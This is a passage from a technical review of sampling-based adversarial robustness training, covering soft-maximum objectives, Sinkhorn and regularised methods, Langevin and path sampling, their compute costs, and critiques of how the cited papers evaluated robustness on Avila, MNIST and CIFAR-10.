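At this temperature, the soft maximum is almost equal to the ordinary maximum. The estimate always lies within τ log N of the largest sampled loss, and here τ log N is about 0.0013. For comparison, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when a network gives the correct class a probability of one half.

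The weights also collapse onto a single draw. If the loss varies by 1 over the perturbation set, in the same way as the linear test loss, the two highest of 500,000 sampled losses differ by about 0.01 on average, which is 100 times the temperature. The weight spreads over several draws only when the loss hardly varies, and robust training can help little on those examples. So the algorithm in effect trained on the worst of N draws for each example.

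The theory doesn't guarantee that such a run is accurate. Its bound on the smoothing bias is useful. For m = 8 and ε = 0.3, the soft maximum lies within about 0.0074 + 0.00006l of the true one, where l is again the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. But the bound on the sampling error is too large to be useful. Even if the loss has a range of only Δ = 1, the bound is about 10^4,336, although the error can't exceed 1. For Δ = 5, keeping the factor exp(Δ/τ)/√N below 1 requires a temperature of about 0.76, which is 7,600 times the one in the experiment.

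The covering argument for plain random search gives a better bound here. For one example and a model fixed before the draws, it shows that the largest of 500,000 sampled losses is within 0.13l of the true maximum with 95% probability. This bound is informative but only a modest improvement, since the loss at the unperturbed example is already within 0.3l of the maximum without any draws.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching an eight-dimensional cube, following gradients and trying several hundred thousand random points. The random points were good enough. Piat and colleagues did not compare the soft maximum with simply taking the largest loss, so it is unclear whether the soft maximum contributed anything. They also kept τ and N fixed, so the run did not test the convergence theorem for a falling temperature.

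A smaller N would also have been worth trying. On the linear test loss with m = 8, 1,000 draws typically reach 60% of the maximum and 10,000 draws reach 70%. Going from 10,000 to 500,000 draws takes 50 times as much computation and adds only 12 percentage points.

### Eleven hours against 47 minutes

At ε = 0.3, PGD training took 47 minutes and sampling took 11 hours, on the same A100 GPU and with the same number of updates. Piat and colleagues call the longer training time the main drawback of their method. They add that sampling is easier to run in parallel, because each update needs one large forward and backward pass, whereas PGD needs many in sequence.

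The timing refers to the settings in the appendix, so it most likely belongs to 150,000 draws. A memory estimate supports this. To compute gradients, the GPU normally keeps the output of every unit for every perturbed input. The network has 412 units, each output takes four bytes, and a batch of 100 examples with 500,000 draws each has 50 million perturbed inputs. Storing these outputs would take 82 gigabytes, slightly more than the 80 available on the largest A100, while 150,000 draws would take 25 gigabytes. The program could still have used 500,000 draws by splitting each batch into portions.

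Sampling took 14 times as long as PGD but sent about 3,700 times as many inputs through the network. For each training example, it sent 150,000 inputs per epoch, while PGD with 40 steps sent 41. The GPU must therefore have processed about 260 times as many inputs per second during sampling.

The reason is probably the small size of the network. PGD training on Avila involves about 6.5 million sequential forward and backward passes, each on a batch of only 100 short rows of numbers. The training takes 47 minutes in total, so each pass takes less than half a millisecond. Much of that time goes into starting the computation, and most of a large GPU sits idle during the pass, whereas sampling makes use of the idle capacity.

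So the parallelism argument is correct for Avila, and without parallelism the gap would have been far wider than 14. But the argument applies poorly to image networks. An ordinary batch of images already uses most of a GPU's capacity, so the running time is much closer to proportional to the number of inputs.

### The same method on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Training for 100 epochs with 500,000 draws per image takes

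$$50{,}000\times100\times500{,}000=2.5\times10^{12}$$

forward and backward passes of single images through the network. PGD training with ten steps takes 11 passes per image and epoch, or 5.5 × 10⁷ in total. Sampling therefore needs about 45,000 times as many.

The Avila timing allows a rough conversion into hours. With 150,000 draws, that run made 10,430 × 1,500 × 150,000 = 2.3 × 10¹² passes, which is nearly the same number, but the passes differ in size. One row of Avila data takes 44,000 multiplications. The usual small-picture version of ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, takes about 0.56 billion for one CIFAR-10 image, or 12,600 times as many.

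| Training on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | Passes | Time on one A100, at the arithmetic speed of the Avila run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 3.3 hours |
| Sampling, 500,000 draws | 2.5 × 10¹² | 17 years |

If the 11 hours on Avila were actually for 500,000 draws, the GPU worked faster than this calculation assumes, and the two estimated times fall to one hour and five years. Image networks can also use faster 16-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second. Even at that speed, which real training doesn't sustain, the sampling run would take about ten months.

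At τ = 0.0001, one draw gets nearly all the weight, so a programmer could compute the loss at every draw and the gradient only at the one with the highest loss. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so skipping almost all of them cuts the total to about a third. Sampling would then take around 15,000 times as much computation as ten-step PGD, and the 17 years would fall to just under six.

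The draws are independent, so more GPUs could shorten training. But even with this saving, sampling would need about 15,000 GPUs, with the work divided perfectly among them, to finish as soon as PGD training does on one. With unlimited hardware, sampling could be at most 11 times as fast as ten-step PGD, because an update by sampling would take as long as one forward and one backward pass, while ten-step PGD takes 11 of each in sequence.

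Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Piat and colleagues note that memory limits N in practice, and that the known workarounds for larger batches drastically increase computing time. In a ResNet-18, the convolutional layers output about 614,000 numbers per image, which take up 2.5 megabytes. Storing these outputs for 500,000 perturbed copies of one image would take 1.2 terabytes, about 15 times the memory of the largest A100. But when one draw has nearly all the weight, the program can process the copies in batches and store only the highest loss so far and the perturbation that produced it.

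Even after all this computation, the search would still be poor. On the linear test loss with m = 3,072, the largest of 500,000 draws reaches less than 5% of the true maximum. In the computing time of ten-step PGD, sampling could run only 33 forward passes per image, and the largest of 33 draws reaches about 2%.

Piat and colleagues concede that scaling to large networks with high-dimensional inputs remains a challenge. They suggest sampling by Langevin diffusion, which follows gradients with added noise, as a possible remedy.

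### How random draws flatter a model

Piat and colleagues also use random draws to measure robustness, and they acknowledge that high dimension may make the resulting worst-case robustness accuracy unreliable. They still consider it more representative than accuracy under PGD, provided N is large, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

This reasoning overlooks that either search can miss misclassifications but cannot report false ones. Both accuracies are therefore at or above the true robust accuracy on the test set, and the lower one is always closer to it, whether or not either search has a convergence guarantee. The best way to use both searches is to count an example as a failure if either finds a misclassification.

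A linear classifier with equal weights on all m inputs shows how large the difference can be. In this example, the permitted perturbations form a cube, and the test examples' distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly between zero and twice the distance that the adversary can cover. The adversary can then make the classifier mislabel exactly half of the examples, so the true robust accuracy is 50%, and a single gradient step per example is enough to measure it. The table shows the accuracy that 500,000 random draws per example would give.

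| m | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under 500,000 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 784 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 3,072 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 150,528 | 50% | 50% | over 99% |

With eight inputs, the error is noticeable but tolerable, whereas on images the measure can't be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. Suppose every CIFAR-10 image lay so close to a linear model's decision boundary that the adversary could cross it with a tenth of its allowed perturbation. The true robust accuracy would be zero, but 500,000 random draws per image would almost certainly give a score of 100%, the same as for a perfectly robust model. Real networks are not linear, so the exact percentages will differ. Random draws are a worthwhile second check when PGD fails, as it did on rotations and translations, but their score alone is very weak evidence of robustness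 to pixel perturbations.

Piat and colleagues point out that PGD attacks favour networks trained on PGD attacks. By the same logic, an evaluation with uniform random draws favours networks trained on uniform random draws. The Avila comparison includes no third attack that differs from both training methods, so it may not compare the two robust methods fairly.

Piat and colleagues also computed an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, using a method called LipSDP. The bound tended to fall as ε rose, for both robust methods. It limits how much the network's outputs can change within the perturbation set. If the correct class's score exceeds all the others by more than such a change could overcome, no permitted perturbation can cause an error. Counting the examples that meet this condition would give a lower limit on robust accuracy, complementing the upper limits from PGD and random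 draws. Piat and colleagues plot the Lipschitz bounds but do not make this count, so the true robust accuracy of the Avila networks could be anywhere below the measured values.

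## Regularised and noise-based training on image data

In their 2024 paper, *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, Jie Wang, Rui Gao and Yao Xie trained image classifiers with about four random perturbations per example, whereas Piat and colleagues specified half a million for data with eight columns. Wang and colleagues minimise the same soft maximum, but with a gradient estimator that needs less computation and at a much higher temperature. The higher temperature explains most of the difference in the number of perturbations. At that temperature, the soft maximum of the loss on an image-sized input can be very close to the average loss under random noise.

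### Other ways to charge the adversary

In the soft maximum, an adversary chooses a distribution μ of perturbations and pays τ times its relative entropy from the uniform distribution U. Wang, Gao and Xie allow a whole family of charges. Let ρ be the density of μ relative to U, and let φ be a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The robust loss of one example becomes

$$\max_{\mu}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}L-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_U\,\phi(\rho)\big\}.$$

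The average of φ(ρ) is a φ-divergence, and φ(x) = x log x − x + 1 gives relative entropy and the soft maximum. They prove that the same value equals

$$\inf_{c}\ \Big\{c+\tau\,\mathbb{E}_U\,\phi^*\!\Big(\frac{L-c}{\tau}\Big)\Big\},\qquad \phi^*(s)=\sup_{x\ge 0}\,\{sx-\phi(x)\},$$

so a search over distributions becomes a search for one number c, plus an average that random draws can estimate.

Besides relative entropy, they recommend the quadratic charge φ(x) = (x² − 1)/2. Under this charge, the adversary weights each perturbation in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, and ignores perturbations below it. This avoids the numerical errors that exponentials cause at small τ, and also limits the sampling error. The total charge is τ(R − 1)/2, where R is again the average of ρ² under uniform sampling. For the adversary's optimal weighting, this total is at most the range Δ of the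 loss, so R is at most 1 + 2Δ/τ, whereas under relative entropy R can grow exponentially in Δ/τ.

The quadratic charge is much harsher on concentrated distributions, however. For the linear test loss, a value of 0.5 requires a μ whose average loss is at least 0.5. The earlier Chernoff calculation implies that the relative entropy of such a μ is at least 0.4086m, and log R is never smaller than the relative entropy. The charge can be at most 0.5, so

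$$\tau\ \le\ \frac{1}{e^{0.4086m}-1}.$$

The required τ is 0.04 for m = 8 and 10^(−139) for m = 784, whereas τ = 0.0003 was enough with relative entropy for m = 784. The sampling error now grows slowly as τ falls, but τ has to fall exponentially as m increases.

Another option, φ(x) = max(x − 1, 0), penalises the adversary by τ for each unit of probability it moves. The resulting value is at most τ below the true maximum in any dimension, so the smoothing bias no longer depends on m. But the formula for this value contains the true maximum, and a sample provides only the largest loss among its draws. For the test loss with τ = 0.5 and m = 784, the value is 0.5, while 500,000 draws give an estimate of about 0. The estimate is this low because all the sampled losses lie within 0.5 of each other, in which case it equals their mean.

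As with relative entropy, the sampled value cannot exceed the largest sampled loss for any φ, because the charge is never negative.

### Gaussian draws in Sinkhorn robust training

The same three researchers had earlier smoothed the distributional form of robust training. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds relative entropy to the cost of moving probability:

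$$W_h(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,c+h\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes\nu)\big\}.$$

Here π again runs over joint distributions of P and Q, h sets the strength of the smoothing, and ν is a reference measure such as ordinary volume. With a multiplier γ on the distance, the robust loss of one example is, up to a constant,

$$\gamma h\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim K}\exp\!\left(\frac{L(\theta,z+u)}{\gamma h}\right),$$

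where the density of K is proportional to exp(−c/h). This is a soft maximum with temperature γh and draws from K instead of the uniform distribution. If moving an example by u costs ‖u‖²/2, then K is Gaussian noise with variance h in each coordinate. The 2021 theory requires a finite cost, whereas a hard limit on the perturbation makes the cost infinite outside the ball. The later paper covers that case.

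The smoothing was partly meant to make the worst-case distribution more realistic. In the Wasserstein problem, this distribution typically moves the data to a few isolated points, while in the Sinkhorn version it spreads them out. This is a good reason to use the Sinkhorn version for measurement errors or drifting data, but a weaker one for adversarial examples, because an attacker needs only one misclassified image.

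Gaussian draws have an advantage that a linear loss makes visible. Suppose the loss has input gradient g. Without smoothing, the worst perturbation is u* = g/γ, and it adds ‖g‖²/(2γ) to the loss after the cost of moving. The Gaussian soft maximum adds exactly the same amount for every h and every m, so the smoothing bias is zero. The Gibbs distribution is the same Gaussian shifted by u*, and its relative entropy is ‖u*‖²/(2h). By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the number of draws needed is about

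$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\|u^*\|^2}{2h}\right).$$

The required number of draws does not depend explicitly on the dimension m, and a handful is enough if the standard deviation √h in each coordinate equals the length of the adversarial perturbation u*. But the total length of that noise is about √m‖u*‖, which is 28 times the length of u* for an MNIST digit and 388 times for an ImageNet photograph. Unlike a linear function, a neural network probably behaves differently that far from the original image. If the noise is only as long as u*, then h = ‖u*‖²/m and the number of draws rises to e^(m/2), or about 10^170 for MNIST.

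### A gradient from four draws on average

The sampled gradient of the soft maximum is biased, and reducing the bias normally takes more draws at every step. Wang, Gao and Xie use multilevel Monte Carlo to get the bias of a large sample at the average cost of a small one. The user picks a top level J, and 2^J is the largest number of draws. For each gradient estimate, the algorithm then does the following:

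1. It picks a training example and a random level j between 0 and J, with probability p_j = 2^(−j)/(2 − 2^(−J)).
2. It draws 2^j perturbations and computes the gradient of their sampled soft maximum.
3. If j is above 0, it splits the draws into two halves, computes the same gradient for each half, and subtracts the average of these two gradients.
4. It divides the result by p_j.

Each half at level j has as many draws as a full sample at level j − 1. When one adds up the expected contributions of all levels, the subtracted terms therefore cancel the full-sample terms one level below. Only the expected gradient from 2^J draws remains. The average number of draws is

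$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}p_j\,2^j=\frac{J+1}{2-2^{-J}}.$$

For J = 7, the top level in the image experiments, each estimate uses an average of 4.02 perturbations instead of 128. About half of all estimates use only one, and one in 255 uses all 128.

For J = 19, the average would be ten draws instead of 524,288, but whether this removes the computing problem of the Avila method depends on the temperature. At a high temperature, the full sample and its halves give similar gradients, so the differences shrink as j rises and dividing by p_j does little harm. Under weight collapse, the full-sample gradient is the gradient at the worst perturbation drawn. One half contains that perturbation and the other has a different worst one, so the difference is half the gap between two individual gradients. This gap may hardly shrink as j rises.

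The variance then grows roughly as 2^(J+2). For J = 19, undoing the increase would require averaging about two million estimates, which would take more draws than the plain method needs. The multilevel estimator also has the same target as the plain one. With J = 7, it estimates the soft maximum of 128 draws, which for the linear test loss with m = 784 is typically at most about 5% of the true maximum.

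### Constants behind the convergence rates

For a loss that is convex in the parameters, Wang, Gao and Xie prove that the multilevel method comes within an error a of the best objective value after about 1/a² draws, ignoring logarithms, while the plain estimator needs about 1/a³. For smooth non-convex losses with the relative-entropy penalty, the multilevel method needs about 1/a⁴ draws to reach a point where a measure of the gradient is at most a. Both multilevel rates are close to the usual rates of stochastic gradient descent without an inner maximum, and neither depends on m.

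Two conditions of the convex result can hide a dependence on dimension. The first is a fixed bound on R − 1, computed for the sampled weights, but R is 4.31^m for the soft maximum of the linear test loss at half its true maximum. The second is that the quantiles of the loss under random perturbation change at a bounded rate, which holds if the density of the loss values stays above some positive number over their whole range.

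The linear test loss violates the condition on the density when m is 2 or more, although Wang, Gao and Xie call these assumptions relatively mild. Its density near the maximum is proportional to (1 − t)^(m−1), which falls to zero at t = 1. A smooth loss with a single rounded peak inside the ball violates the condition when m is above 2. Sampling is hard in these cases because only a vanishing share of perturbations comes close to the maximum. For relative entropy, another lemma in the paper gives a bound that does not require the density condition but contains a factor of exp(2Δ/τ).

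The non-convex result has its constants in the proof. With B again as the longest gradient of the loss, the top level must satisfy

$$2^J\ \ge\ \frac{4B^2e^{4\Delta/\tau}}{a^2}.$$

With Δ = 5, B = 1, a = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, the temperature used in the image experiments, the proof requires J = 41, and an estimate at that level would use two trillion draws. The number of gradient estimates grows by the same exponential factor, and the smoothness constant contributes another factor of exp(2Δ/τ). The total therefore contains a factor of exp(6Δ/τ), which is 3 × 10¹⁴ here.

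Part of this growth is an artefact of the proof. The second derivative of the soft maximum is a weighted average of the second derivatives of the loss, plus 1/τ times the weighted covariance of the loss gradients. If the second derivatives of the loss are at most S, the smoothness constant is at most S + B²/τ, which has no exponential term.

In the worst case, the number of draws must grow exponentially in Δ/τ. Suppose the loss is Δ on a share exp(−Δ/τ) of the perturbations and 0 elsewhere. The Gibbs distribution puts about half its mass on that share, so an accurate gradient takes at least about exp(Δ/τ) draws. The relative entropy of a Gibbs distribution never exceeds Δ/τ, so the entropy rule never requires many more than exp(Δ/τ) draws.

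For Δ = 5 and τ = 0.9, exp(Δ/τ) is about 259. A few hundred draws should therefore be enough to estimate the soft maximum in any dimension, whether the input is an image or a row of eight measurements. We still need to check how far this soft maximum lies above the average loss.

### Three penalties at small radii

Wang, Gao and Xie answer this for small perturbations by expanding the objective as ε and τ both go to zero. For a smooth loss, the objective approaches the ordinary training loss plus a penalty whose form depends on ε/τ. Let b be a random point in the unit ball, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ‖·‖∗ the norm that measures how much a unit perturbation can raise a linear function.

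| Limit of ε/τ | Added penalty, averaged over training examples |
|---|---|
| Infinity | ε‖∇L‖∗ |
| A positive constant | τ log E exp(ε ∇L·b/τ), for the relative-entropy charge |
| Zero | (ε²/2τ) Var(∇L·b), if φ″(1) = 1 |

The gradient norm in the first row measures how much an adversary can raise a linear loss, and the variance in the last row measures how much the loss fluctuates under random noise. The middle row moves from one to the other as the constant grows.

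The theorem is weaker than it appears for the variance penalty. It allows any error that is small compared with ε, but the penalty is also that small in the theorem's limit, so the statement would still hold with the penalty set to zero. The proof gives a stronger result, because its remainder is of order ε² and the penalty is of order ε²/τ, which dominates as τ goes to zero.

The effect of dimension on the variance penalty is easy to calculate for a Euclidean ball. The volume within radius r is proportional to r^m, so the average squared length of a uniform draw from the unit ball is

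$$\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2=\frac{\int_0^1 r^{m+1}\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^{m-1}\,dr}=\frac{m}{m+2}.$$

All m coordinates have the same variance by symmetry, so each has 1/(m + 2), and different coordinates are uncorrelated. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(\nabla L\cdot b)=\frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{m+2},$$

and the penalty is ε²‖∇L‖²/(2τ(m + 2)). At a fixed temperature, it fades in proportion to 1/(m + 2), although the adversary can still raise the loss by ε‖∇L‖. The table shows a linear loss that an adversary can raise by exactly 1.

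| m | Increase in the soft maximum at τ = 0.9 | Temperature at which the increase is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| 784 | 0.00071 | 0.00077 |
| 3,072 | 0.00018 | 0.00020 |
| 150,528 | 0.0000037 | 0.0000040 |

Wang, Gao and Xie set τ = 2ε in their image experiments so that training would fall between the gradient-norm and variance penalties. In high dimension, however, the ratio ε/τ does not reliably show where that middle lies. The gradient-norm penalty starts to dominate only when ε‖∇L‖/τ is comparable to m, so for 784 pixels a ratio of one half is far into the variance regime unless the gradients are very large.

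Plain noise training, which is the limit of infinite temperature, already adds a term of similar size. A random draw from the ball raises the average loss by about ε²/(2(m + 2)) times the sum of the loss's second derivatives. For a linear two-class model with the logistic loss, the variance penalty is (1 − p)/(τp) times this term, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. At τ = 0.9, the penalty is only 12% of the noise term when p = 0.9, but the two are about equal when p = 0.5, so the soft maximum matters more for examples with lower p.

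The gradient-norm penalty doesn't require random draws. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the robust objective equals the ordinary loss plus this penalty, with an error of order ε² that is uniform over the parameters. Their proof covers both Wasserstein adversaries and those with a fixed limit on each example, and requires bounded second derivatives. A program can compute the penalty by double backpropagation, which finds the gradient with respect to the input and then differentiates its norm with respect to the parameters. For small ε, a few passes through the network approximate the robust objective, which sampling approaches only at very low temperatures.

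The linear approximation may fail at larger radii. Wang, Gao and Xie show a one-dimensional loss with many peaks for which the slope at the centre points to the wrong maximum. This is a fair objection to single-step gradient methods, but it applies less to PGD, which recomputes the gradient after each step. In their example, a grid of 10,000 points can also cover the whole perturbation set.

### Tests on small images

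Wang, Gao and Xie ran their image experiments on MNIST and two datasets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The network had three convolutional layers with ELU activations and one fully connected layer. They trained it for 30 epochs with ε = 0.45, τ = 0.9 and J = 7. For comparison, they trained the same network in three other ways: without perturbations, with one gradient step per example, and with 15 gradient steps per example.

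They then tested the networks on uniform noise and on 15-step projected gradient attacks, in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. They plot error rates against perturbation size and give no table of accuracies. In these plots, the regularised method has the lowest error throughout, and its advantage is clearest at large perturbations.

The attacks are too weak to establish an advantage over 15-step adversarial training, which would be remarkable for a method that averages four random draws. Every attack used a step size of 0.1. If the steps have that length in the Euclidean norm, 15 of them can move an image by at most 1.5, so the attack could not use all of a larger budget. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that adapt their own step sizes. One of the four needs no gradients, which helps expose networks that seem robust only because their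 gradients mislead an attacker. Wang, Gao and Xie did not use AutoAttack or a comparable combination.

The training radius may also have affected the ranking. All methods were trained at ε = 0.45, and the regularised method did best at large perturbations. Adversarial training usually works best near the radius used in training, so it would be fairer to retrain each method for each test radius.

The experiment also has no baseline trained on plain random noise, so it cannot separate the effect of the soft maximum from that of the noise. The calculations above suggest that the difference between training on the soft maximum and training on plain noise may be small. If a linear loss has equal weights on 784 pixels and an adversary bounded in the maximum norm can raise it by 5, its standard deviation under uniform noise is 0.10, and the soft maximum at τ = 0.9 is only 0.006 above the average.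 Four draws are plenty to estimate such a target. A real network's loss may vary much more under noise of this size, and a plot of the sampled losses would have shown whether it does.

The same paper has stronger evidence in low dimensions. In one simulation, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart using only four variables, the position and speed of the cart and of the pole. The researchers trained one controller normally and another on the soft maximum over random changes to the state. When they made gravity five times as strong, the robust controller averaged 418 over ten trials and the ordinary one 271. The sampled method also did better than a single gradient step in a pricing problem with ten input variables. Both results are consistent with those on Avila, where sampling came close to PGD training on eight inputs.

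The Sinkhorn version has since been tested on colour images, though with small models. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that logistic regression on CIFAR-10 withstood one-step and PGD attacks better after Sinkhorn training than after ordinary training or training with an f-divergence, which reweights the training examples but doesn't alter the images. It reports similar accuracy on unperturbed images for all three. Outperforming these two alternatives is a weak test of robustness to altered pixels. Logistic regression is also close to the linear case, in which Gaussian draws have no smoothing bias.

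*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) applies the method to a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper shows images that the Sinkhorn adversary has altered and describes the changes as meaningful in context. These images help explain what the adversary does, but they don't measure how well the network resists a different attack.

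These experiments don't show whether uniform draws can train an image network when the temperature is low enough for the soft maximum to be close to the true one. Piat and colleagues trained at τ = 0.0001 but on only eight inputs, while Wang, Gao and Xie trained on 784 pixels at a temperature 9,000 times as high.

### How much noise would match an adversary

Noise training can be exactly optimal against a limited adversary. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, study dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training and scales up the rest. They consider an adversary who multiplies each input by independent random noise, and prove that dropout noise is this adversary's best choice for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression. With m inputs, computing the average loss exactly would take 2^m evaluations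 per example, but random draws estimate it well because it is an average. Independent noise cannot line up with the gradient, which makes the loss easy to estimate but also makes the adversary weak.

Ordinary noise has the same problem against pixel perturbations. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes errors 1% of the time, a flat boundary lies 2.33σ from the image. For a linear classifier with equal weights on m pixels, an adversary can reach this boundary by changing each pixel by only 2.33σ/√m.

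| Data set | Change per pixel that reaches the boundary, for σ = 0.1 | Usual test radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 0.15/255 | 4/255 |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and 1/255 is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. Noise of σ = 0.1 is clearly visible. Moving the boundary out to the usual radius with the same 1% error rate would require a σ of about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet, enough noise to obscure most images. Real networks weight pixels unevenly, which lowers the required σ. If the effective number of coordinates were a tenth of m, it would fall by a factor of about three, to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on ImageNet.

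A sampling method for images therefore has to compete with gradient-based training at these radii, under strong attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench provides a common standard, ranking defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2024, its leading CIFAR-10 networks, trained on perturbations found by gradient steps, had passed 70% accuracy at a radius of 8/255. The error curves on 28-by-28 images cannot be compared with that figure because they come from easier datasets and weaker attacks.

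## Sampling guided by gradients or by earlier draws

The sampling methods described so far draw nearly all their perturbations independently of the losses already found, and they never use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Independent draws are easy to analyse and to run in parallel, but they search inefficiently. A single backward pass through a network gives the slope of the loss in all m input directions. On the linear test loss with m = 784, one gradient step can reach the maximum of 1, whereas 500,000 independent draws typically reach 0.095.

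### Gradient ascent with noise

A Markov chain produces each perturbation by changing the previous one. If the rule for the changes is right, the chain eventually visits each region as often as a chosen target distribution requires. The Langevin update is such a rule. For a target with density π, it takes a small step uphill on log π, adds Gaussian noise ξ and projects the result back onto the perturbation set:

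$$u\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(u+\eta\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi\big).$$

When the target is the Gibbs distribution, ∇log π equals ∇L/τ. With α = η/τ as the step size, the update becomes

$$u\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(u+\alpha\,\nabla L+\sqrt{2\alpha\tau}\,\xi\big).$$

At τ = 0, the noise disappears and the update becomes projected gradient ascent. PGD under the maximum norm uses the same update but replaces the gradient with its sign.

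A chain of this kind could replace the weighted average of N uniform draws in training. The gradient of the soft maximum is the average of ∇L over the Gibbs distribution, so ∇L at a single perturbation drawn from that distribution is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. For the linear test loss at τ = 0.232/m, where the soft maximum is 0.5, the average loss under the Gibbs distribution is 0.768. The coordinates move independently, and the upward drift in each does not depend on m. With η = 0.001, about 500 steps bring the loss to within a few hundredths of 0.768 in any dimension, while uniform sampling needed around 10^393 draws for m = 784.

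### Norms between the average and the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, used Markov chains to measure robustness on a scale from random noise to the worst case. For a loss that is never negative, they take the q-norm over random perturbations,

$$\|L\|_q=\big(\mathbb{E}_U\,L^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

At q = 1 the q-norm is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Its logarithm is the soft maximum of log L at temperature 1/q, so the earlier results apply here too, including that q has to grow with the dimension. Adding 1 to the linear test loss gives it an average of 1 and a maximum of 2. For large m, the q-norm of this loss reaches 1.5 only when q is about 7m, which is about 5,500 for MNIST and 21,500 for CIFAR-10.

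Averaging L^q over uniform draws fails at large q for the same reason as averaging exponentials at a low temperature. Rice and colleagues avoid this with path sampling, a technique from physics. Let E_t be the average under a density proportional to L^t. The derivative of log E_U L^t with respect to t is E_t[log L], and integrating from 0 to q gives

$$\log\|L\|_q=\frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_t[\log L]\,dt.$$

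The algorithm raises t from 0 to q in equal steps. At each value of t, it updates the previous perturbation with a Markov chain and records the loss. The sampling therefore starts with uniform noise and gradually concentrates on perturbations with high loss. The estimate is the geometric mean of the recorded losses.

For pixel perturbations, the chain uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random momentum. The algorithm moves the particle in several small steps, using the gradient of log L to update the momentum and reflecting the particle off the boundary of the perturbation set. It then accepts or rejects the final position with a probability that corrects for the error from the finite step size.

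Rice and colleagues compared this with uniform draws, giving both methods 2,000 iterations per example on MNIST (radius 0.3) and 500 on CIFAR-10 (radius 0.03). The table shows their estimates at q = 1,000, where the estimate from uniform draws is within 1% of the largest sampled loss.

| Data set and training | Average loss | Uniform draws, q = 1,000 | Path sampling, q = 1,000 | Loss found by PGD |
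|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.043 | 0.268 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.187 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.453 | 1.216 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

These figures also test the largest-of-N estimate on real image networks. For both CIFAR-10 networks, the highest loss among 500 uniform draws was about 4% of the way from the average loss to the loss found by PGD. The calculation for the linear test loss predicts 3%. On MNIST it predicts 7%, and the measured shares were 2% for the standard network and 18% for the PGD-trained one. The linear calculation is roughly right for CIFAR-10 but less reliable for MNIST. PGD may have missed the true maximum, in which case the real shares are smaller than those measured.

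Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as the more accurate one. Plain Monte Carlo does underestimate the q-norm on average, because the q-th root is a concave function. The path estimate isn't guaranteed to err on the low side, because t changes before the chain has settled. Still, the two methods agree at q = 1, and the gap at q = 1,000 is too wide for small errors to explain. The comparison counts a gradient step as one iteration, although it takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Tripling the number of uniform draws to correct for this would barely raise the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

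Path sampling gained less on small geometric changes. Rice and colleagues let the adversary flip, rotate, rescale and crop 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced the Hamiltonian chain with one that proposes random changes and needs no gradients. At q = 1,000 on a standard network, uniform draws gave an estimate of 3.865, path sampling gave 4.889, and the largest losses found averaged 5.625. With so few parameters, uniform draws covered about two thirds of the distance from the average. The chain took 20 steps for each recorded loss, so it evaluated roughly 20 times as many transformations as uniform sampling, and some of its advantage must come from the extra computation.

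Training on the q-norm was less successful. On MNIST, Rice and colleagues gave each method 50 iterations per example and trained at q = 1,000. The average loss under a PGD attack was 3.488 with uniform draws, 1.646 with path sampling, and 0.270 with PGD training. Path sampling therefore more than halved the loss from uniform draws, but its loss was still about six times that of PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples required made training difficult. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) repeats this objection and adds that the value of q has no clear relationship to the trained model's robustness.

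### An optimal distribution of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reported better results with a Langevin sampler, including on CIFAR-10. They first replace each example's maximum loss with a number t that must be at least as large as the loss at every permitted perturbation. The problem is called semi-infinite because this gives infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight for violating it. For each example, the multipliers add up to 1, so they form a probability density λ over perturbations, and the robust loss becomes the largest average loss that any λ can produce.

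They then derive the best density among those with a finite average square:

$$\lambda^*(u)=\frac{\max\{L(\theta,z+u)-c,\,0\}}{\gamma}.$$

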